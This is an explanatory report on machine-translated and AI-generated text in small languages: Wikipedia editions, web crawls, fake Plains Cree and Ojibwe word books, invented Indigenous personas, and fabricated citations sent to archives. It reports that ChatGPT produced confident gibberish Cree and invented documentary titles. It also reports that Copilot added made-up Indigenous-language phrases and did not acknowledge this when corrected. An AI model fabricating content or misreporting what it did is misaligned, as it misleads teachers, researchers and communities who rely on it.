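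Tatariya and colleagues checked the tiers against other evidence, but none of the checks involved speakers reading the articles. One check used Depth+, a score that multiplies an edition's number of editors by its edits per page and by its ratio of articles to other pages. Its correlation with their results was 0.31, which is fairly weak. Cree is near the top on Depth+ but in Tier 3, perhaps because the script filter removes so many Latin letters. They also trained small models on the text with and without filtering, and the results were mostly similar. That suggests the filters removed little of value, but it does not show how good the remaining text is.

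### Bad text from before the chatbots

Researchers found poor text in African-language Wikipedias well before chatbots could have written it. In *Massive vs. Curated Embeddings for Low-Resourced Languages*, Alabi, Amponsah-Kaakyire and colleagues (2019) examined text in Yorùbá and in Twi, a major language of Ghana, and found that some Yorùbá Wikipedia articles had lost all their accents and underdots. This is a serious fault because only these marks distinguish the Yorùbá words for money, broom, business, honour, hand and group.

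The Twi edition had only about 5,800 words of usable text at the time. It contained many English words, spelling mistakes, a mixture of the Asante and Akuapem dialects, and sentences phrased like a second-language learner's. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) repeats the finding and describes some of the text as "clearly written by non-native speakers".

None of this shows that machines wrote the articles. Alabi and colleagues attribute the missing marks in Yorùbá mainly to keyboards and other devices that make them hard to type, which leads many fluent speakers to leave them out too. A learner of Twi and a translation program can both produce unnatural sentences, and it may be impossible to tell afterwards which one did. If an edition was already in poor shape in 2019, someone who estimates today that a third of it is unnatural can't attribute all of that to machine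 translation.

Alabi and colleagues also examined a downloadable Yorùbá word list of about 150,000 entries. They estimated that 135,000 of the entries belonged to other languages, such as English, French and Arabic. The list came from Common Crawl and Wikipedia together, although people sometimes cite findings like this as evidence about Wikipedia. A list drawn only from Wikipedia had about 22,000 words.

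Twi also shows that the filtering results need some care. Tatariya and colleagues name it in their discussion among the languages in the two lowest tiers, with "serious quality issues", but their full list of editions puts it in Tier 1. The list is more likely to reflect the filtering, since their training results also group Twi with Tier 1. If so, an edition that speakers had found full of unnatural sentences passed the filters easily, unless editors had greatly improved it in the meantime.

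The percentage estimates in different rows are shares of different things, so they shouldn't be averaged or ranked.

| Language edition | Estimate | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four African languages | 40–60% of articles are uncorrected machine translations | Volunteers' estimates, reported by MIT Technology Review | Estimates rather than counts |
| Inuktitut | Over two-thirds of longer pages contain machine translation | Audit by MIT Technology Review | Leaves out short pages and counts partly translated ones |
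| Hawaiian | About 35% of words on some pages are incomprehensible | A scholar's reading, reported by MIT Technology Review | Covers only some pages, and people may have written some of the bad text |
| Swahili | 41.5% of 106 articles flagged | Translation tags and bot usernames, in *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* | General concepts only, and includes corrected translations |
| Cebuano | About 99% of articles created by bots | Account records | Doesn't measure the quality of the Cebuano |
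| Cebuano | 80% of articles removed | Near-duplicate removal by Tatariya and colleagues | Leaves over a million bot articles in place |
| Yorùbá | Almost 60% of articles removed | Exact-match removal by Tatariya and colleagues | Many were empty pages rather than bad text |
| All except English | About 29% of articles removed | Three filters, by Tatariya and colleagues | Misses varied mistranslations, and a few huge editions dominate |
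| Twi | No percentage; unnatural sentences and English words | Examination of the text by Alabi and colleagues | Very little text, and people may have written it |
| Creoles | No percentage; sentences often incomprehensible | Speakers' checks for Lent and colleagues | No breakdown by language or by cause |

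## How much of the wider web in these languages is machine-translated?

Nobody seems to have measured the machine-translated share of the web in any one small language. The best evidence, which covers 90 languages together, suggests that by 2020 machines had produced most of the translated sentences in the smaller ones. It doesn't show how much of all the text in those languages was translated. More recent research estimates how many pages contain AI-written text, but groups all languages other than English together.

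A Wikipedia edition has a list of pages that are supposed to be in one language, but on the open web researchers first have to find such pages, which proved much harder than they expected.

### Finding text in the right language

*Language ID in the Wild* (Caswell, Breiner and colleagues, 2020) describes a Google team's attempt to collect web text in hundreds of languages. The team searched about 100 billion web documents with a program that could recognise 224 languages. On clean test sentences, the program's median score was 96.8 out of 100, counting both wrong labels and missed sentences. People who spoke each language, or a close relative of it, then checked samples of the collected text. In the median language they checked, only about 5% of the sentences were in the right language.

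Much of the gap arises for the same reason that a Lombard collection can fill with English: when a language is rare on the web, even a low error rate can let in far more wrong pages than correct ones. Caswell and colleagues give the example of a language with 10,000 pages on a web of 100 billion. A program that finds 99% of them and wrongly accepts only one in 10,000 other pages will collect 9,900 correct pages and about 10 million wrong ones, so less than 0.1% of the collection is in the language.

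Half of the text collected as Oromo, a major language of Ethiopia, consisted of English sentences that contained the word "essay" at least three times. The program identified languages by short runs of letters, and several of the runs in "essay" are among the most common in Oromo. No other language uses the Cherokee script, but some of its characters look like Latin letters and people use them to decorate posts in English, so only 16% of the text collected as Cherokee was in Cherokee.

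Checking the text against lists of known words raised the share labelled with the right language to 97% for Cherokee and 80% for Oromo. A more powerful language-identification model raised the median to 71%, although it did worse than the word lists on both languages.

Public datasets had similar problems. In *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021), 51 volunteers checked 205 samples from five datasets that developers use to train language models and translation systems. Each sample had up to 100 lines in one language, or pairs of lines in two. Fifteen samples had no correct lines, and in 87, fewer than half were correct.

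| Dataset | Contents | Samples | Correct, counting languages equally | Correct, weighted by size |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CCAligned | Translated pairs | 65 | 29% | 54% |
| ParaCrawl | Translated pairs | 21 | 76% | 83% |
| WikiMatrix | Translated pairs from Wikipedia | 20 | 24% | 51% |
| OSCAR | Single languages | 51 | 87% | 99% |
| mC4 | Single languages | 48 | 72% | 93% |

The last two columns help explain why developers had not noticed. A developer sampling random sentences from all of mC4 would mostly see English, Russian and other large languages, and nearly all of that text is fine. Someone who opened the Hawaiian part would find that much of it was Twi, a language spoken in Ghana.

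These percentages are rough because the volunteers deliberately checked many of the smallest collections, and some of them used dictionaries and web searches to check languages they didn't know. On a subset of CCAligned, people who didn't know the language agreed with proficient speakers 79% of the time about whether a pair was correct.

The audit also doesn't measure machine translation, and Kreutzer and colleagues list this as an important gap. Many of the errors have nothing to do with machine translation. In WikiMatrix, for example, software had matched an English sentence naming Boris Johnson as prime minister of the UK with a Dutch one naming Mark Rutte as prime minister of the Netherlands, and people could have written both. A high score doesn't rule out machine translation either, because the volunteers had no category for sentences that were in the right language but unnatural. They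 would have had to mark a clumsy machine translation as correct if its meaning came through.

### Grouping sentences that translate each other

Thompson and colleagues looked for machine translation more directly, by counting how many languages each sentence appears in. They started from ccMatrix, a collection of matching sentence pairs from Common Crawl.

An earlier version in 38 languages shows how the matching works. Schwenk, Wenzek and colleagues (2019), in *CCMatrix*, used a program called LASER to turn each sentence into a list of 1,024 numbers. Sentences with similar meanings get similar lists, whatever language they are in. Similarity alone is an unreliable guide, partly because some sentences are close to a great many others. The score therefore compares the two sentences' similarity with how similar each is to its nearest neighbours in the other language:

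score = similarity of the pair / average similarity to the neighbours

If an English and a Spanish sentence have a similarity of 0.90 and the average for their neighbours is 0.75, the pair scores 1.20. If the average is 0.88, the pair scores only 1.02, because its similarity is barely above average. Schwenk and colleagues kept pairs that scored above 1.06. The software compared sentences across the web, so matching sentences could come from different sites.

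Thompson and colleagues merged the sentence pairs into groups, starting with the highest-scoring pairs. They started a new group if neither sentence was in one yet, added the missing sentence if only one was, and skipped the pair if both were. For example, the pairs "hello"–"hola" and "hello"–"olá" would become one group in English, Spanish and Portuguese. After removing near-duplicates within each language, they had 2.2 billion groups.

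Among sentences that had at least one translation, those in the ten languages with the most text appeared in an average of 4.0 languages, including their own. Sentences in the ten languages with the least text appeared in an average of 8.6, so they had seven or eight translations each on average.

Few website owners would pay for human translations into eight languages, but cost alone proves little. The main evidence is that sentences in larger groups are worse translations. Thompson and colleagues scored them with CometQE, a program that predicts how people would rate a translation. They took a million random sentence pairs for each of eight combinations, such as English to German. The average score fell steadily with the number of languages in the group:

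- 2 languages: 74.5
- 3 or 4 languages: 72.7
- 5 to 7 languages: 70.4
- 8 or more languages: 68.3

The drop of 6.2 points between the first and last of these could have other causes. Looser matches in the larger groups don't seem to explain it, because those groups had higher LASER scores, which indicate closer matches. LASER also favoured machine translations, rating them about three percentage points closer to the original than human ones in most of the combinations tested. Higher LASER scores with lower quality are therefore what one would expect if machines had done the translating.

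Sentence length could also affect the results. English sentences averaged 104 characters in two-language groups and 60 in groups of eight or more. A phrase as short as "Happy birthday" can appear in eight languages without anyone having translated it. However, the drop in quality also appeared among sentences of similar length.

The result is limited because all eight combinations involved only English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese, and nobody scored the translations into the smaller languages. It seems reasonable to extend the result to them, because a site that uses machine translation for German is unlikely to pay a human translator for a language with far fewer readers. But this is an inference, and it has at least one important exception.

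Religious organisations have long had people translate their texts into many languages. Haddow, Bawden and colleagues (2021), in *Survey of Low-Resource Machine Translation*, report that for many language pairs, the only available translations are religious texts or software menus and messages. For Fon (Fongbe) and English, the only collection they found in a large public archive came from Jehovah's Witness publications. A group of matching translations of a Bible verse could easily span fifty languages without any of them being machine-translated.

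Religious texts don't explain the overall pattern. When linguists sorted 10,000 of the English sentences by topic, religion made up 3.4% of those in two-language groups and 5.4% of those in groups of eight or more, while conversation and opinion rose from 22.5% to 40.1%. But these figures cover only the English sentences. In a language where churches publish much of the online text, religious texts could account for many of the large groups.

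### What the 57% figure means

The study's best-known number, 57.1%, is the share of sentences that belonged to groups with versions in three or more languages. People often mistake it for the share of the web that is machine-made.

| Languages in the group | Groups (millions) | Sentences (millions) | Share of sentences |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1,368 | 2,736 | 42.9% |
| 3–4 | 573 | 1,895 | 29.7% |
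| 5–7 | 177 | 1,004 | 15.7% |
| 8 or more | 70 | 745 | 11.7% |

The last three rows add up to 57.1%. The table leaves out sentences with no match in another language, which are the great majority. The crawls behind ccMatrix contained about 71 billion different sentences, and about 7.9 billion of them, or 11%, were in a group before near-duplicates were removed. If the near-duplicates were spread evenly, sentences in groups of three or more languages would be about 6% of the 71 billion.

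The last three rows of the table contain 57% of its sentences, but some of those are original writing. If each of the 820 million groups in those rows has one original sentence, the other 2.8 billion sentences are translations, which is 44% of the sentences in the table. Machines probably produced some of the two-language translations as well, so neither percentage is an estimate of machine translation.

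The 6% is also a poor guide to small languages, because large ones supply most of the sentences. The share of sentences with at least one translation was 9.4% in English and 17.5% in French. Thompson and colleagues could calculate this share for only 54 of the 90 languages, because they had no total sentence counts for the 36 smallest. They conclude that machines generated a large fraction of the whole web in lower-resource languages, but this is an extrapolation for those 36.

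The missing counts could greatly change the estimate. Suppose a language has a million sentences in the groups, 900,000 of them machine-translated. If the crawls contain two million sentences in that language, at least 45% of its text is machine-translated. If they contain 20 million, the known machine translations make up only 4.5%. The average group size would be the same in both cases.

Several possible errors could make the estimated share of machine translation too high or too low. Common Crawl finds new pages by following links, and translated pages often link to each other, so it may collect too many of them. LASER's bias toward machine translation could also inflate the share. But LASER misses more matches in low-resource languages, which would hide some translations. An English sentence mislabeled as a small language could also match its own French and German translations and look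 like part of a larger group.

The results are also getting old, since the crawls ran from December 2017 to February 2020, before ChatGPT. The 90 languages are among the most common online, and the findings don't extend to languages that translation software didn't support at the time. Some of those, such as Inuktut, have gained support since. Translations from the older, worse systems can stay online for as long as someone pays for the site.

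### AI-written pages since 2022

The most recent large estimate is from October 2026. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5.1 million pages that Common Crawl collected between January 2019 and August 2026. It estimates that 23.6% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited. It covers only pages with at least 500 characters of text and leaves out most social media.

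The share was 32.8% for pages only in English, 20.2% for pages in English and another language, and 17.0% for pages with no English. From January 2025, the gap widened as the share rose by about 11 percentage points a year for English-only pages and about 5 for pages with no English.

The 17.0% is a different quantity from the one Thompson and colleagues studied. To correct for false alarms in the detection software, Visokay and colleagues assumed that pages from before 2022 contained almost no AI-written text, so they generally treated any such page the software flagged as a mistake. A page that somebody machine-translated into Swahili in 2018 would therefore count as free of AI text, even if no person wrote any of the Swahili. The 17.0% can't be added to the earlier study's figures, and it doesn't show whether this older kind of machine translation has become more or less common.

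It also reveals very little about any one small language, because it combines every language except English, including French, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. Suppose one in 10,000 pages in that group is in Chichewa. The group's AI-written share would be only 0.01 percentage points higher if all the Chichewa pages were AI-written than if none were. The study sampled about 72,000 pages from a typical crawl, so only two or three of them would be in Chichewa.

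The correction for missed AI text is also less certain outside English. Visokay and colleagues used test texts in eight other languages, including Arabic, German, Bulgarian and Urdu, and one detector rather than two. Of the non-English pages they sampled, 55.5% were in languages with no test texts. When they changed the assumptions in the statistical model, the estimate for pages without English ranged from 13.3% to 18.4%, while the English-only estimate stayed between about 32% and 34%. They warn that the figure doesn't describe any individual language. The lower share outside English is therefore no reason to think that small languages are less affected.

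## What has been found in dictionaries, language books and cultural records?

Speakers and linguists have found language books on Amazon, published under the names of authors who don't seem to exist, that consist largely of wrong translations and invented words. Reports cover at least six Indigenous languages of North America, but Plains Cree appears to be the only one with published corrections of individual entries. Invented Indigenous people, artworks and documents also circulate online. There is much less evidence of fabricated records inside archives.

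### A Plains Cree word book

In October 2024 the linguist Antti Arppe checked sample entries from a series of books on the "most frequently used" words in Plains Cree, an Indigenous language of western Canada. The entries were for the first eight verbs and seven of the top nouns. Arppe works at ALTLab, the University of Alberta's language technology laboratory, which has its own Cree dictionary and corpus.

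| Word in the book | Meaning in the book | Arppe's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| *aya* | have | Roughly right, though Cree has several different stems for this |
| *miyo* | do | "Good" or "well", and it goes in front of a verb |
| *itêw* | be | "He or she speaks to someone" |
| *kiteyimiht* | know | Perhaps a garbled *kiskêyihtam*, "he or she knows something" |
| *mîcisow* | get | "He or she has a meal" |
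| *nitawi* | go | Right meaning, but it isn't a verb by itself |
| *pimpahtâ* | come | Close to the word for "run" |
| *niteh* | want | "My heart" |
| *amisk* | time | "Beaver" |
| *nâpêw* | man | Correct |
| *pimâcihôwin* | way | Close; "journey" or "way of living" |
| *nêhiyawak* | people | "Cree people" |
| *êkwa* | thing | "And" |
| *mêstakâs* | sir | A misspelled "little strand of hair" |
| *pimâtisiwin* | life | Correct |

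Arppe judged five of the eight verbs (*miyo*, *itêw*, *kiteyimiht*, *mîcisow* and *niteh*) and three of the seven nouns (*amisk*, *êkwa* and *mêstakâs*) entirely wrong. Fifteen entries are a small sample, and they come from the top of each list. If software wrote the book, it will have been trained on more examples of common words than of rare ones, so the later entries may well be worse.

It isn't clear which volume each entry comes from, because Arppe writes that for Plains Cree only the volume on adjectives had sample pages, but then lists verbs and nouns. The corrections hold either way, but another linguist would have trouble finding the same pages.

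The order of the entries (*have, do, be, know, get, go, come, want* and *time, man, way, people, thing, sir, life*) suggests a list of the most common words in English, not Cree. Somebody probably took such a list and asked software for a Cree equivalent of each word. That would explain the entry for "sir", a word Arppe wasn't sure has any equivalent in Cree. The same method would make it easy to produce such a book for another language.

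The example sentences have worse problems than the vocabulary. For *aya*, the book gives *Niya aya nâpêw*, "I have a man", which puts Cree-looking words into an English sentence structure: *niya* is "I", *aya* stands in for "have" and *nâpêw* is "man". In Cree the verb itself shows who is doing what to whom, so "I have him" is one word, *nitayâwâw*. The prefix *nit-* means "I", and the ending *-âw* shows that the object is "him" or "her". The verb in the book's sentence has neither.

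Another example, *Nimîcisow niso maskihkiy*, is supposed to mean "I get two medicines". *Nimîcisow* combines the beginning for "I" with the ending for "he or she", a bit like "I eats" in English. The correct form, *nimîcison*, means "I have a meal", not "I get". The word for "medicine" should also be plural after "two". Arppe thinks a linguist with only a superficial knowledge of Cree could at least have written *nimîcin niso maskihkiya*, a stilted way of saying "I eat two medicines".

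Even the English is faulty in places. The example for "life" calls life a journey, then repeats "if you embrace it" three times.

Kevin Lewis, a Cree teacher of the Ministikwan Lake Cree Nation, reached the same conclusion about the adjectives volume. He skimmed the sample text for *Amazon removes questionable Plains Cree language book*, a report by the Canadian Indigenous broadcaster APTN News, and sensed within seconds that something was wrong. Most of the words were mistranslated or weren't Cree. The book translated *nikan*, which means "in the front", as "all", and Lewis didn't recognise *âkayâs* or *kostaw*. The text also used capital letters, which aren't part of the standard spelling that Cree instructors have developed.

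Lewis's most basic objection was to the book's subject. Cree doesn't fully have adjectives, because it is a "verb-based language" in which one long word can be a whole sentence. Someone who knew Cree would be unlikely to plan a volume on its most common adjectives, but someone making the same set of books for every language might.

### Did ChatGPT write it?

Arppe first feared that someone had copied and recombined ALTLab's dictionary and example sentences, but the entries didn't look as if anyone had done that directly. Arppe then remembered that ChatGPT tends to produce an answer whether or not it has a good one, and asked the free version, without logging in, for the ten most common Cree verbs with definitions, example sentences and an index.

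ChatGPT supplied all of it. One or two entries were about right, such as *wapahtam* for "see", but Arppe describes most of the output as gibberish that looks like Cree. A reader who knows no Cree can still see the problem, because the same words are given different meanings. *Mīcisow* is given as "to eat" in the list of verbs and "good" in a later list of adjectives, and *kīhkīw* is given first as "to sing" and then as "big". Within the list of adjectives alone, *oskâpêk* is given as a bear, a mouse and a fruit.

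Like the ChatGPT output, the books contain real Cree words with the wrong meanings, other words that only look like Cree, and sentences with little Cree grammar. When asked for ten adjectives, ChatGPT also produced them without mentioning that Cree has hardly any. Cree writers mark a long vowel with either a flat line (*ā*) or a circumflex (*â*), and a careful author would use only one. The books mix them, as does ChatGPT, whose *nîhkwā* has both in one word.

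This is good evidence that a chatbot could have written the books, but it doesn't prove that one did. The entries differ. For example, *mîcisow* is "get" in the book and "eat" in ChatGPT's list of verbs. Another language model, a poor translation program or a careless person with a word list could have made the same kinds of mistake. Nobody has published the prompts or traced the person who uploaded the files.

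When Arppe asked ChatGPT for a thousand Cree nouns, it gave him only ten. Whoever made the books would have needed a less restricted version or many requests, though one person could send a hundred requests for ten words each in an afternoon, or use a short script to send them automatically.

APTN News ran the introduction to the adjectives book through three AI detectors, and all three rated it 100% AI-generated. Such tools make mistakes, and a result for the introduction doesn't establish whether AI wrote the Cree entries. Still, AI authorship seems very likely given the detector results, the looping English sentence and the resemblance to ChatGPT's lists. The Cree is wrong regardless of who wrote it, so the case against the books holds even if AI wasn't involved.

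### The same book in other languages

Laurie McLeod-Shabogesic coordinates language work for the Anishinabek Nation, a political organisation of First Nations in Ontario, and collects new material in Anishinaabemowin, as Ojibwe speakers call their language. She bought the Ojibwe version, *The Most Frequently Used Ojibwe Verbs* by "Noah Whitecloud". According to Becking, in *Fraudulent Anishinaabemowin resources a serious concern*, she thought it had a nice layout and would look like a great resource at first glance, but found it "riddled with inaccurate translations". When she asked around, she learned that her son, who teaches the language, had already come across it.

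McLeod-Shabogesic noticed that the supposed author is always a lifelong teacher and language advocate, while the name and home community change with the language. The listed author of the Plains Cree books is "Thomas Bear", whose biography describes a distinguished expert who gives workshops and seminars. Lewis had never heard of Bear, although Plains Cree instructors are a small group and usually know who is publishing. APTN News found no trace of such a person outside Amazon.

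The books' ISBNs, which publishers get from an official agency to identify each edition, also looked false. A search for the ISBN on the Plains Cree adjectives book returned nothing. David Gerhard, head of computer science at the University of Manitoba, told APTN News that an invented ISBN is the "big tell" for books like these. One failed search doesn't prove the number was invented, since search tools can miss self-published titles, but it fits with the fact that nobody can find the book's author.

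There is much less evidence for the other languages. APTN News mentions a Blackfoot book with a near-identical cover. Becking names Inuktitut and Yurok, a language of northern California, but doesn't quote an entry from either. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can AI help revitalize Indigenous languages* cites a December 2024 report in the *Montreal Gazette* about how-to books for learners of Abenaki, a language of Quebec and New England. Amazon sold those books too, and they contained incorrect translations and words that aren't Abenaki, but they may not belong to the same series.

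Arppe found similar books for languages from outside North America, including Kannada, Sanskrit and Norn. Norn, a Scandinavian language of Orkney and Shetland, died out long before anyone could record it, and so little of it survives that it's hard to see how anyone could work out its most frequent words. The Sanskrit book seemed to have more in it, and some of its words matched Google Translate, but Arppe couldn't tell how much of the rest was nonsense. A language model would probably do better with Sanskrit than with Cree because there is far more Sanskrit online.

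Manx Radio reports that some travel booklets about the Isle of Man were AI-generated and included photographs unrelated to the island. They weren't Manx language books, but they're a useful comparison, mainly because of how Amazon responded.

### What Amazon and other booksellers did

Amazon removed the Plains Cree adjectives book and several other titles after APTN News contacted the company, but a few similar books stayed on sale. The Ojibwe series became "currently unavailable" after an outcry on social media and later returned under new listings.

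In the Isle of Man case, the heritage campaigner Charles Guard wrote to complain to the member of parliament for the English constituency where Amazon has the distribution centre that handled the booklets. The MP wrote to Amazon, which removed the booklets and introduced a system of red flags. Guard told Manx Radio he was pleased with the change.

As far as is known, Amazon acted in all of these cases only after somebody complained. It may have blocked other books before anyone saw them, but outsiders would have no way of knowing.

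Amazon allows AI-generated books but requires publishers to tell the company about text, images or translations that an AI tool created. Publishers don't have to disclose using AI to edit or check work they wrote themselves. A spokesperson told APTN News that when Amazon finds books that break its guidelines, it takes steps such as removing them and suspending publishers' accounts. But the disclosure rule depends on publishers' honesty, and a publisher who has invented a Cree teacher is unlikely to disclose the use of AI.

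Amazon also limits each author to ten new titles a week. The American Scholar's *Who Is Blake Whiting?* describes an author with no biography or online presence who published more than a dozen books in a week. Even if Amazon enforced the limit strictly, it would allow 520 titles a year under one name, and it would hardly affect a series with a different invented author for each language.

Willamette Week's *How AI-generated books ended up on Powells.com and other indie sites* (2026) describes AI-generated books that have also appeared on the websites of independent booksellers in Portland, Oregon. Powell's, the best known of them, has no written policy for finding or removing such books, and its representative wanted more transparency in the data from the distributor Ingram. Two smaller shops, Broadway and Two Rivers, have signed a pledge not to stock AI-generated books knowingly. The word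 "knowingly" greatly limits the pledge for a book such as a Cree phrasebook, because few booksellers could tell a good one from a bad one.

### How many such books are there?

No one seems to have counted the fraudulent books in Indigenous languages, and the available counts cover other parts of the market. *A study of nearly 15,000 self-published Amazon books* (Kalau, 2026) reports that titles with a lot of AI-generated content made up a fifth of the catalogue, which would be about 3,000 of the books studied. *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’* (Rogelberg, 2026), apparently describing the same study, puts the number of books that were at least half AI-generated in the thousands.

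The AI-heavy titles earned barely an eighth of sales revenue, so on average each made a little over half as much as each of the other books. That could still be worthwhile for someone who spends almost nothing on writing them. The language books are also expensive for what they offer, at 45 to 65 Canadian dollars each.

The figure of one-fifth for AI-generated books does not necessarily apply to Cree or Ojibwe. A small language may have so few genuine books that one fraudulent series could make up most of the Amazon search results, or it may have no fraudulent books at all.

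Indicator's *Amazon is selling hundreds of seemingly AI-generated biographies for children* shows how someone might get a better count of suspicious language books. In about a week, the publication found 517 nonfiction children's books that appeared to be partly or fully AI-generated, based on errors on the front covers, very productive authors nobody could identify and artificial-looking profile pictures. The language books also have near-identical covers and untraceable authors, so someone could count the suspicious listings without knowing Cree, though only a speaker could judge how bad each book is.

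### Invented people and pictures

The language books' false authors are one example of a wider practice of using AI to invent Indigenous people. The best-documented case is "Bush Legend", an AI-generated Aboriginal man called Jarren who introduces Australian animals in short videos on TikTok, Facebook and Instagram. *Social media accounts featuring AI-generated Indigenous host slammed as 'digital Blackface'* (Guenzler, 2026) reports that a South African man living in New Zealand runs the accounts, which had close to 200,000 followers between them.

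In January 2026, Tamika Worrell, an Aboriginal scholar of critical Indigenous studies at Macquarie University in Sydney, wrote an article about the videos. Live Science reprinted it as *Indigenous TikTok star 'Bush Legend' is actually AI-generated*. Worrell points out that the account profiles and some of the captions disclose the use of AI. But many viewers never open the profile. One viewer praised Jarren's energy and said his voice was great to listen to.

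The facts about animals may be accurate, but Worrell objects to the use of an Aboriginal man's likeness, with ochre on his skin and cultural jewellery, by someone who probably has no connection to any Aboriginal community and can make money from it. She calls this "AI Blakface" ("Blak" is a spelling many Aboriginal people use for themselves). In Te Ao Māori News' *Man behind digital blackface controversy revealed as living in NZ* (2026), Worrell adds that the persona and the didgeridoo music behind it are an attempt to "create cultural authority".

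In one of the videos, the character replied that he wasn't there to represent any culture or group and that people who disliked the videos could scroll on. Worrell responds by asking why, if the videos are only about animals, they need an Aboriginal presenter at all, which seems hard to answer.

Worrell describes the account as part of a growing influx of such material, but doesn't give a figure. Academica's *How AI impacts Indigenous language learning resources, intellectual property* summarises an earlier article in which she raised a different problem, that AI systems treat different Indigenous groups as one. Jarren, who seems to belong to no particular people, is a fair example.

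A website called We-News invented an Inuk reporter in much the same way. "Leah Qammaniq" supposedly grew up in the North and covers food security, self-government and daily life in Nunavut. Lafontaine found in *‘The theft is blatant’* that she is one of 121 AI "journalists" on the site, and that her stories repackage work by northern outlets, including CBC North and Lafontaine's own paper, Nunatsiaq News. The site describes her as an AI correspondent, but Ahmed Al-Rawi, who studies disinformation at Simon Fraser University, thinks readers will still be confused because each article comes with a picture of a human-looking author.

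So the words may be largely accurate while the supposed witness is invented, which is a different problem from the Cree book's. The pictures are less reliable. An image of the Kivalliq Games, a regional sports event, showed an outdoor scene, although the walrus pull was the only event held outdoors. In twenty years, someone could easily mistake it for a local reporter's photograph.

In 2025 several history-themed Facebook pages shared a fake picture of Aboriginal rock art in which the cultural content itself was invented. It showed a tall, thin figure on a sandstone cliff, about six metres high, with four people standing below. The caption described it as a painting of Wandjina, thousands of years old, from the Kimberley region of Western Australia. Wandjina is a creation spirit associated with rain and sacred to the Worrorra, Ngarinyin and Wununbul peoples.

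In *AI-generated Aboriginal art fakes 'disrespectful and upsetting'* (Dirga, 2025), the Ngarinyin Worrorra artist Kirsty Burgu said the image was nowhere near Wandjina. The figure had six fingers and lacked the halo that represents cumulus clouds. The archaeologist Sven Ouzman added that real Wandjina usually appear inside rock shelters, with large eyes and no mouth. Paint on an exposed cliff would also be very unlikely to last thousands of years.

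As with Lewis and the Cree book, people who knew the tradition quickly saw the mistakes. Most people on Facebook would have needed other clues, such as a person in the picture with an improbably long arm. Some posts used the same image, occasionally flipped left to right, as evidence of an ancient discovery in India.

A chatbot can invent cultural material even when its user doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Alterator, Maddox and colleagues (2025), in *What teachers need to know before using AI for Indigenous education*, tested ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot with requests an Australian teacher might make, including one for a Welcome to Country, a ceremony in which an elder welcomes visitors to their people's land. Anyone may give the more modest Acknowledgement of Country, and Copilot explained the difference correctly. It then added phrases to its draft Acknowledgement that nobody had asked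 for, supposedly in an Indigenous language but using words that don't exist. When the researchers objected, Copilot removed the phrases, but its reply didn't acknowledge what it had done.

For a lesson on Indigenous Australians in the Second World War, ChatGPT similarly listed documentaries whose titles combined parts of real but unrelated titles. When Alterator and colleagues questioned the list, it gave detailed advice on how to find the films, and conceded only after persistent questioning.

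These examples show what the programs did in a few conversations, not how often they do it, and newer versions may do better. They also don't show that any teacher used the material. But if a school printed a made-up phrase in its Acknowledgement, most people in the room couldn't tell it from a real one.

### Requests for records that don't exist

Archives also receive requests for documents that chatbots have invented. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which runs a large historical archive, has published a warning about this. *Important notice* lists invented catalogue numbers, document descriptions and platforms. It also assures researchers that failing to find a reference doesn't mean the Red Cross is withholding something.

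The Library of Virginia estimates that ChatGPT wrote about 15% of the reference questions it receives by email, according to Vergano's *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*. Only some of those questions cite something that doesn't exist, so the share of requests for imaginary records must be lower.

Unique documents cause the most trouble. A librarian can check other libraries' catalogues and be fairly sure within minutes whether a book exists. A letter or a field notebook may be the only copy in the world, and may be in a box whose contents nobody has listed individually. Sarah Falls, who manages the Virginia library's work with researchers, told Vergano that it is "much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist". The library expects to limit the time its staff spend on such checks.

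Invented citations are also getting harder to recognise, as they sound more plausible than they used to. A Michigan librarian told the public broadcaster WKAR (2026) that before ChatGPT, a citation from a reader almost certainly referred to something real, even if it was hard to get hold of.

All three are general collections. There don't seem to be comparable figures for archives of Indigenous material, though these archives hold items whose existence is hard to rule out, such as a single recording of an elder or one linguist's notes. A family looking for a recording of a grandparent could spend months searching for a tape that a chatbot made up.

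### Has any of it got into the archives themselves?

There is very little evidence that machine-generated text has contaminated Indigenous-language archives, and no well-documented case appears to have come to light. An invented reference in an email does not change the collection. Contamination would occur only if staff accepted a fabricated document, or added machine-written text to the descriptions and transcripts that people use to find genuine ones.

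That may be because it rarely happens, since archivists normally record where an item came from and much of what they hold is older than any chatbot. It may also be because nobody has looked. Finding a false text in a small language takes a fluent reader, as the Cree book shows, and an archive with thousands of items is unlikely to have someone free to read them all.

Some archives have begun to show users machine-written text. In *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of instant history*, Finn and Khosrowi describe chatbots that answer historical questions from a collection, such as what happened on 1 January 1944, with a short passage and references to the sources used. The European Parliament's archives and a Luxembourg collection each have one. The answers don't change the documents, and readers can check them against the references. But a reader who doesn't check may copy the passage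 into an essay or a community history and credit the archive for it.

Machine transcripts are probably the more serious risk for Indigenous languages. Many archives hold recordings that have never been transcribed, and speech-recognition software offers a cheap way to make them searchable. But the software has to produce some text, and in a language it has barely been trained on, it may well write similar-sounding words from a larger language or strings that merely look right. If the archive files the result as the transcript, people who search the collection will find the software's guesses and miss any story in which it got the key words wrong. Documented cases are lacking here too. A bad transcript is at least easier to correct than an invented document, provided the archive keeps the recording, because a speaker of the language can listen to it and transcribe it again.

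## Does contaminated text make later models worse?

Developers train models on public web pages, so a mistake in a small language's records can end up in the next model's training data. This has probably made some models worse, but the evidence is indirect. No one appears to have traced an error in any particular language from a web page into a model and then onto a new page. In experiments, models produce less varied text after repeated training on other models' output, and small models sometimes improve when researchers remove repetitive Wikipedia articles from the training data. But machine-generated text can improve translation for small languages if developers select it deliberately and check it.

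### How the loop would work

MIT Technology Review called the problem a "doom spiral" in 2025. It has four steps:

1. Someone who can't read a language publishes a machine translation on its Wikipedia.
2. A developer copies the edition, or a web crawl that includes it, into a training corpus.
3. A model trains on the corpus and learns the wrong words as if speakers used them.
4. Someone else uses the model to write a new article, which the next developer copies along with the old one.

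Each bad page matters more when a language has fewer pages. English has thousands of pages about volcanoes, so one page with the wrong word for lava makes little difference to a model. In a language with few pages, the only article on volcanoes may contain the only word for lava in the model's training data.

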